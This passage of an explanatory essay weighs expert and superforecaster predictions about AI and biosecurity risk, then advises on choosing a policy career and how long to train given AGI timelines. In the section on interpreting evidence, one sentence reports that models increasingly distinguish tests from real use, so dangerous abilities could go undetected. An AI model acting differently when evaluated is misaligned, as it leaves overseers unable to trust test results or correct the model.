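Experts expected AI to reach high test scores later than it did, but they were too quick to expect it to give novices practical help. Assuming that AI is more dangerous than experts think would therefore not correct for both errors. A minister who hears that a model has passed a virology test should also ask what an untrained person could do with it and how recent the evidence is.

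### Forecasting is only one use of an expert

Defenders of expertise can accept all of this and reply that governments mostly need experts for work other than forecasting. Somebody has to design a screening system for DNA orders, and a superforecaster with no training in biology would not know which sequences to look for. Designers can also get the prompt feedback that long-range forecasters lack. Officials can send a DNA company test orders, for example, and see within weeks which ones get through its screening.

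Experts are also needed to interpret evidence. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 100 experts to summarise research for governments, and makes no policy recommendations. It warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. A minister's adviser who didn't know this might put too much trust in a reassuring test result. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm.

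Experts can also be biased in how they judge evidence. In Bo and colleagues' survey of AI safety and ethics researchers, those from technical backgrounds tended to value studies involving people less than other researchers did. A panel of only engineers might overlook a good trial of how people use a model, so it helps to include at least one reviewer who has run such trials.

The reply has a limit, because some decisions depend on a forecast. Officials who decide how much to spend on a safeguard need some idea of how likely the danger is, though a rough idea is often enough. In the institute's 2025 study, the median expert estimated that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the annual risk of a large epidemic would be 1.25 percent. With mandatory DNA screening and protections against tricking AI models into giving dangerous answers, it would fall to 0.4 percent. For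 an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the safeguards would then prevent 850 deaths a year on average:

**(0.0125 − 0.004) × 100,000 = 850**

If the experts' probabilities were ten times too high, the figure would be 85. A government that would pay for the safeguards in either case can act without settling whose probabilities are right, but one considering a much more expensive measure does need to settle this, and should be told how far apart the forecasters are.

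### Making judgement checkable

The simplest practice is to write forecasts down with a probability, a date and a clear rule for deciding what happened. "AI may soon help terrorists" can never turn out wrong. Anyone can score a numerical forecast afterwards, for instance with the Brier score:

**score = (probability − outcome)²**

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 2.3 percent forecast scores about 0.95, an 8.6 percent forecast about 0.84, and a 50 percent forecast 0.25. We can't learn much about a forecaster from one question, because a sensible forecaster will sometimes give a low probability to something that happens. But a pattern over dozens of questions, such as underestimating AI, is hard to dismiss.

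Anyone who keeps such records should compare them with a simple rule, such as predicting that nothing will change or that current trends will continue. On the 38 resolved questions in the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either rule, partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't occur, which favours such rules. Accuracy on those questions also had almost no correlation with people's estimates of risk by 2100, so an expert's accurate forecasts of AI test results don't show that she is right about extinction.

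The evidence for combining forecasts is stronger. The median of the tournament participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a large gain for little work. An office with six advisers could collect their estimates separately before a meeting and start the discussion from the median instead of the opinion of whoever speaks first.

Asking the same people again also helps show why forecasts change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date in surveys of AI researchers for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most work, moved from 2061 in a 2018 publication to 2047 in a 2023 survey. It is unclear whether researchers were responding to evidence or repeating an old habit of predicting that such AI is 15 to 25 years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's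 panel follows individuals over time, which should make the two easier to tell apart. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a question first asked in the summer of 2025.

The evidence for structured disagreement, in which opponents explain their reasons under agreed rules, is mixed. The 2022 tournament paid people to persuade each other, but they largely failed to do so. Some participants blamed the format, including slow written replies and hasty notes, and one wanted live calls. A more modest aim is to find out which facts would change people's minds. METR (2025) tried this with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would predict if AI systems achieved various hypothetical results. This pilot was too small to show whether the method improves decisions.

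New evidence seems to reduce disagreement more than argument does. After Parry and colleagues told forecasters the result of the Boston trial and showed them one another's predictions, the forecasters' estimates of epidemic risk moved considerably closer together. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Nobody can say how much of this change came from the trial result and how much from seeing other people's predictions, and forecasters who agree can still be wrong.

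Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, a method Klein devised, for decisions whose results nobody can judge in time. A team describes its plan, imagines that it has ended in disaster, and spends two minutes writing down why. Everyone then reads out a reason, starting with the leader, which makes it easier for junior staff to voice doubts. A premortem in 2010 might have alerted American officials to the risk that a larger firm would buy their ventilator supplier. Kahneman and Klein cite research suggesting that people produce more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain, but they cite no trial showing that teams who hold premortems make better decisions. A premortem takes only a few minutes per plan, so it is worth trying even without such a trial.

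## How should a person choose a field and decide how long to train?

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades, which makes it hard for a student to decide how long to train. A doctorate in virology or machine learning might make her far more useful in six years, or she might finish it after other people have made the decisions she hoped to influence. But the length of training is secondary until she has found a field that suits her.

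### Comparing the fields

A person's existing skills usually deserve the most weight, because they are the factor she knows most about. A lawyer who drafts regulations can learn the basics of AI models in a few months, whereas a machine-learning engineer needs three years of law school to become a lawyer in the United States.

The scarcity of a skill is harder to judge, since most claims of shortages come from organisations that recruit for the field. Someone choosing a field can ask an employer how many qualified people applied for its last vacancy and how long it took to fill. A skill can also be rare because hardly anyone pays for it. Few people specialise in verifying compliance with biological arms control, but the support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention has only four posts.

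Plans also change, for example when a government cuts an agency or a donor withdraws funding. The table compares how long a beginner typically needs to train in each field and where else she could use what she learned.

| Field | Typical training for a beginner | Other uses | Exposure to politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI | A first degree, sometimes a doctorate | Most of the technology industry | Low in research, high in government testing |
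| Security studies | A master's of one or two years | Defence, diplomacy, intelligence | High |
| China | Several years of language study | Trade, journalism, business | High, and from two governments |
| Public health and biology | A master's of one or two years, or a doctorate of three to six | Health departments, hospitals, drug companies | Moderate, but high in an outbreak |
| Law | Three years after a first degree in the US | Almost any sector, mostly in one country | High in a legislature, lower in a company |
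| Information security | A degree, or training on the job | Almost any large employer | Usually low |
| Operations | Training on the job | Almost any employer | Usually low |

Information security and operations look best for someone who worries about ending up with skills they can't use. China expertise is the riskiest of these choices, because it takes years to acquire and a diplomatic dispute can rule out many of its uses.

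Some people dislike politics enough that they should avoid the jobs closest to it. 80,000 Hours describes Washington as heavy on networking and status, and says that someone trying to enter a new area there might have 20 to 30 informal conversations over coffee. A person who dreads such conversations will probably be happier in research or technical work.

### Exploring early, redeploying later

A student can try several fields because a wrong choice takes up little of her time. 80,000 Hours suggests that people with a technical background try some highly technical work, a policy internship and a job in industry. If she learns during a ten-week summer job in a legislator's office that she hates negotiating over wording, she may avoid spending a decade in the wrong career.

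Someone in mid-career gives up more by starting again. In its advice on biosecurity, 80,000 Hours tells experienced people to use the strengths they already have, which may mean changing jobs or learning something new but seldom means complete retraining. A hospital purchasing manager could learn how respirators expire and how laboratories test them, and then help to run a national stockpile. If she took a biology degree instead, she would spend years training, only to compete with much younger people who had more experience in the field. The advice has exceptions, such as a scientist who has just finished a biotechnology doctorate and has never tried policy.

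Seniority also affects how urgently a person should act. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argues that people should plan for several possible speeds of AI progress and need not all bet on the fastest. A senior official can change a contract or a testing rule this year, so she gains most by using her authority now, while a new graduate has little authority and more to gain from training.

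Helen Toner explored several kinds of work on her way into AI policy. After a degree in chemical engineering in Melbourne, she worked in consulting and then researched possible grants at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, which looked for effective uses of charitable money. She later moved to Beijing to learn about AI in China. CSET, a Georgetown think tank that opened in 2019, recruited her to help build it, and she took a master's in security studies while working there. Open Philanthropy was CSET's founding donor, so her contacts may have helped as much as her knowledge.

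D. A. Henderson, who worked in biology, had a longer apprenticeship. He qualified as a doctor in 1954 and joined the Epidemic Intelligence Service the next year as an alternative to ordinary military service. 80,000 Hours says he used his position at the CDC to form the programme that eradicated smallpox. He led that programme at the World Health Organization from 1966 to 1977, then ran a school of public health. He was nearly 70 when he founded the Johns Hopkins biodefence centre, where he could use his experience of smallpox to advise on how to prepare for an attack with the virus.

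CSET and the smallpox eradication programme did not exist when Toner and Henderson were 22, so neither could have planned these careers at that age. Both already had useful experience when an opening appeared. People who prepared just as well but found no opening are seldom written about, so these two cases are weak evidence of anyone's odds.

### Six years of training or one?

A simple calculation helps with the question of how long to train. Let h be the chance, each year, that other people settle the decisions she hopes to influence, and let L be the number of years before she starts work. The path then keeps this share of its value:

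**share kept = (1 − h)ᴸ**

If h is 5 percent, a six-year doctorate keeps 0.95⁶, or 74 percent, and a one-year fellowship keeps 95 percent. To break even, the doctorate must make her about 1.3 times as useful as the fellowship would. If h is 15 percent, the doctorate keeps 38 percent and the fellowship 85 percent, so the doctorate must make her about 2.3 times as useful.

No one can measure h, but forecasts of AI give some idea of its range. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects faster progress than most forecasters do. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able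 to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026 expected much slower progress. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a strong professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. This definition is close to the AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone, so differences in definition explain little of the gap between the two forecasts.

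80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports a middle position from the forecasting site Metaculus. As of February 2026, Metaculus users gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. Their definition of AGI also requires some robotic abilities.

If we assume that the arrival of such AI settles everything, these forecasts give rough values of h. For example, the expert panel's figures imply about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 (80 percent of 25 percent), or a little under 2 percent a year.

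| Source of h | h per year | One-year fellowship keeps | Six-year doctorate keeps | Doctorate must be this many times as useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | 2% | 98% | 89% | 1.1 |
| Metaculus | 8% | 92% | 61% | 1.5 |
| Lifland and colleagues, middle of their range | 46% | 54% | 2% | 22 |

If the panel's figures are right, a student can almost ignore AI when deciding whether to do a doctorate. But six years of training for AI policy would be nearly pointless if Lifland and colleagues are right, and even a one-year fellowship would be a gamble.

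Treating h as constant is a simplification. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead gave a 60 percent chance that AI would be able to replace a leading company's human programmers by January 2030, and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. This implies a chance of about 24 percent a year until 2030, but only 13 percent a year from then until 2035. If AI still can't replace those programmers in 2030, a student who is still training then has less reason to hurry than before.

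### How much weight can the fast forecasts bear?

The November forecasts rest heavily on one report. METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Lifland and colleagues put the part due to AI at 1.7 times the historical pace. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given that result less than a 4 percent chance. They published quickly and acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors.

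In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the length of real tasks AI could complete with 80 percent success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than such forecasts predict. Real work is messier than tests that a computer can mark. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied.

The slow forecasts have problems too. The panel answered before METR's report appeared, and experts have repeatedly underestimated AI. During the survey, a new model reached a task length of 3.1 hours at 80 percent success, close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

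Forecasts of AI progress also change much faster than anyone can finish a degree, so a student can't change course at each revision. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Eli Lifland as saying that his median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The Metaculus median, by contrast, moved two years later in the year to February 2026. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, and argues that a plan should work whether or not transformative AI comes that year. For most students, this favours training that is still useful if they leave early.

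### What the calculation leaves out

Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, argues against giving AI forecasts much weight. He was then an adviser at 80,000 Hours but wrote in a personal capacity. Using the Metaculus forecast of the time, he calculated that a career delayed by six years would keep 45 percent of its value, so a doctorate would be worth it if it slightly more than doubled a person's impact. He considered the forecast unreliable and thought a person's fit with a particular doctorate could easily matter more.

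He also disagreed that a doctorate is six years of doing nothing useful, since students publish research during it. One of his examples was Collin Burns, who wrote a notable AI paper in the second year of his doctorate and later directed the American testing centre for four days. Some careers require the degree, so a person who skips it enters a different career instead of reaching the same one sooner. Dropping out of a doctorate is also easier than getting into one later.

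A commenter replied that early work is worth more in a growing field, partly because some research has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people can't do ten years of it in one year. If the field grows 10 percent a year and a year's work loses value in proportion, five extra years of delay multiply the break-even point by 1.1⁵, or about 1.6. With h at 5 percent, the doctorate would then have to make a person 2.1 times as useful, not 1.3. Lawsen answered that later work can be better informed and that experienced people may become more valuable as a field fills with beginners. The commenter is right that the effect could be large, but nobody has measured it.

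The formula also omits the length of the later career. With h at 5 percent and 40 working years ahead, a student can expect about 12 years of useful work after a doctorate and 16 after a fellowship, so the doctorate must make her 1.4 times as useful as the fellowship would. Someone with ten working years left can expect 2.7 years after a doctorate and 7.0 after a fellowship, so the doctorate must make her 2.6 times as useful. This gives older professionals a good reason to avoid long degrees, whatever they believe about AI.

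No single event settles everything. Legislators may settle the main rules for AI years before AI can do all office work, or they may keep rewriting them long afterwards. In pandemic preparedness, the same decisions come up again with every budget and outbreak, so h is probably lower for a virologist than for an AI policy researcher, though AI could transform biology too.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* adds that doctoral students often wait months or years to learn whether their work succeeded, and may see a supervisor only once a week. With h at 15 percent, a three-year doctorate is worthwhile if it makes a person only 1.4 times as useful as a one-year fellowship would. A student who needs the degree but worries about time might therefore choose Britain over the United States, since British doctorates are usually shorter.

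### Will AI do the junior work?

Newcomers to policy usually begin by collecting sources, summarising documents and drafting, all of which AI can now do to some extent. In 2025 the British government tried an AI tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The tool sorted the responses into themes, and officials found the results close to their own.

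Saving time on such tasks may not reduce the number of posts. In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 officials, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But in a 2025 evaluation, the Department for Business and Trade found no firm evidence that its own trial had raised productivity. Both trials used much weaker systems than those of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a study of how many junior policy posts AI has replaced.

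The closest evidence comes from the technology industry. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expects people with up to a year's experience to remain a small share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies, and some experts cite AI as a reason. Ministries and think tanks hire differently, so this is only a warning sign for people seeking jobs there.

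Todd told Qureshi that automating part of a job often increases employment in it. He pointed to radiologists, who spend only about a third of their time analysing images and whose numbers have grown even though AI reads images well. If a research assistant who writes briefings spends half her time searching and drafting, and AI halves that, she can do her old work in three-quarters of the time. Her office could then cut one post in four or ask for a third more briefings. A committee with more bills than it can review would probably choose the briefings, but a think tank that has just lost a grant might cut the post.

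AI also competes with analysts who make predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Ministers more often ask what would happen if they adopted a certain policy. Experts told the blog that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, though they expected it to improve gradually.

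A fast summary or a tidy first draft will therefore impress employers less. It will matter more whether a newcomer can tell when a summary is wrong, get an honest answer from an official who would never put it in writing, or inspect a laboratory in person. Todd advises people to start with what is valuable now and adjust from there, which seems sensible because nobody knows how fast AI will take over each task.

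Newcomers learn to judge a briefing by writing bad ones and having a supervisor correct them. If AI writes every draft, they may never acquire the judgement that would make them worth employing. A junior analyst could write her own version first, compare it with the AI's, and ask her supervisor which is better and why.

### How newcomers do harm

80,000 Hours rates the risk of accidental harm as higher in government than in most other governance careers, because a bad law is much harder to reverse than a bad think-tank paper. Its examples include tying AI safety to one political camp, giving the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is, and suppressing a technology that would have been very useful.

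People can become associated with a political party early in their careers. In the United States, even past donations to one party can disqualify someone from many posts under the other. Partisan association can also hurt the cause, because opponents can easily dismiss a safety bill whose main advocates all come from one party. Staff can reduce this risk by finding a sponsor from the other party before the bill becomes public.

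False reassurance often comes from leaving something out. If an official announces that a model has "passed government tests" and the tests covered only hacking, a hospital might assume that someone has also checked the model's medical advice. The official could prevent this by naming the most important thing nobody tested. Likewise, if a health department's test misses one of the measles strains, the department could say so when it reports no measles in its sewage.

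Someone acting alone can do damage with a good idea. A new analyst might publish a draft audit law without knowing that committee staff have spent months persuading companies to accept a different one. Her draft could give the companies a reason to reopen the negotiation. Calling the staff first might have prevented this. But newcomers shouldn't need permission to criticise, and people who consult only their friends can all make the same mistake. It helps to consult at least one person who has no stake in the proposal and one who is likely to oppose it.

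Rules that serve their purpose can still hold back useful technology. A DNA-screening law that delayed every unusual order for weeks would hinder terrorists, but it would also hinder laboratories designing tests during an outbreak.

### The case for doing something else

Many capable people should not enter this field. Some of its jobs attract dozens of qualified applicants, so the person who gets one may add little. A skilled infectious-disease nurse who leaves a short-staffed hospital for such a job may do less good than before.

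Some people find the arguments about AI catastrophe unconvincing or care more about another problem. Career guides that rank AI first assume the reader shares their values and forecasts. A person who works on tuberculosis because she has seen people die of it isn't obliged to switch, and would probably do worse work on a danger she doesn't believe in.

80,000 Hours warns that burnout is unusually common in government policy jobs because of long hours, insecure posts and constant changes of colleagues. Someone with young children or an illness may reasonably want a steadier job.

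Many ordinary jobs already reduce these risks. A compliance lawyer at a cloud company who checks who is renting its chips is enforcing export policy. An engineer who improves ventilation in a city's schools protects children from flu, and the same improvements would also help slow the next airborne pandemic.
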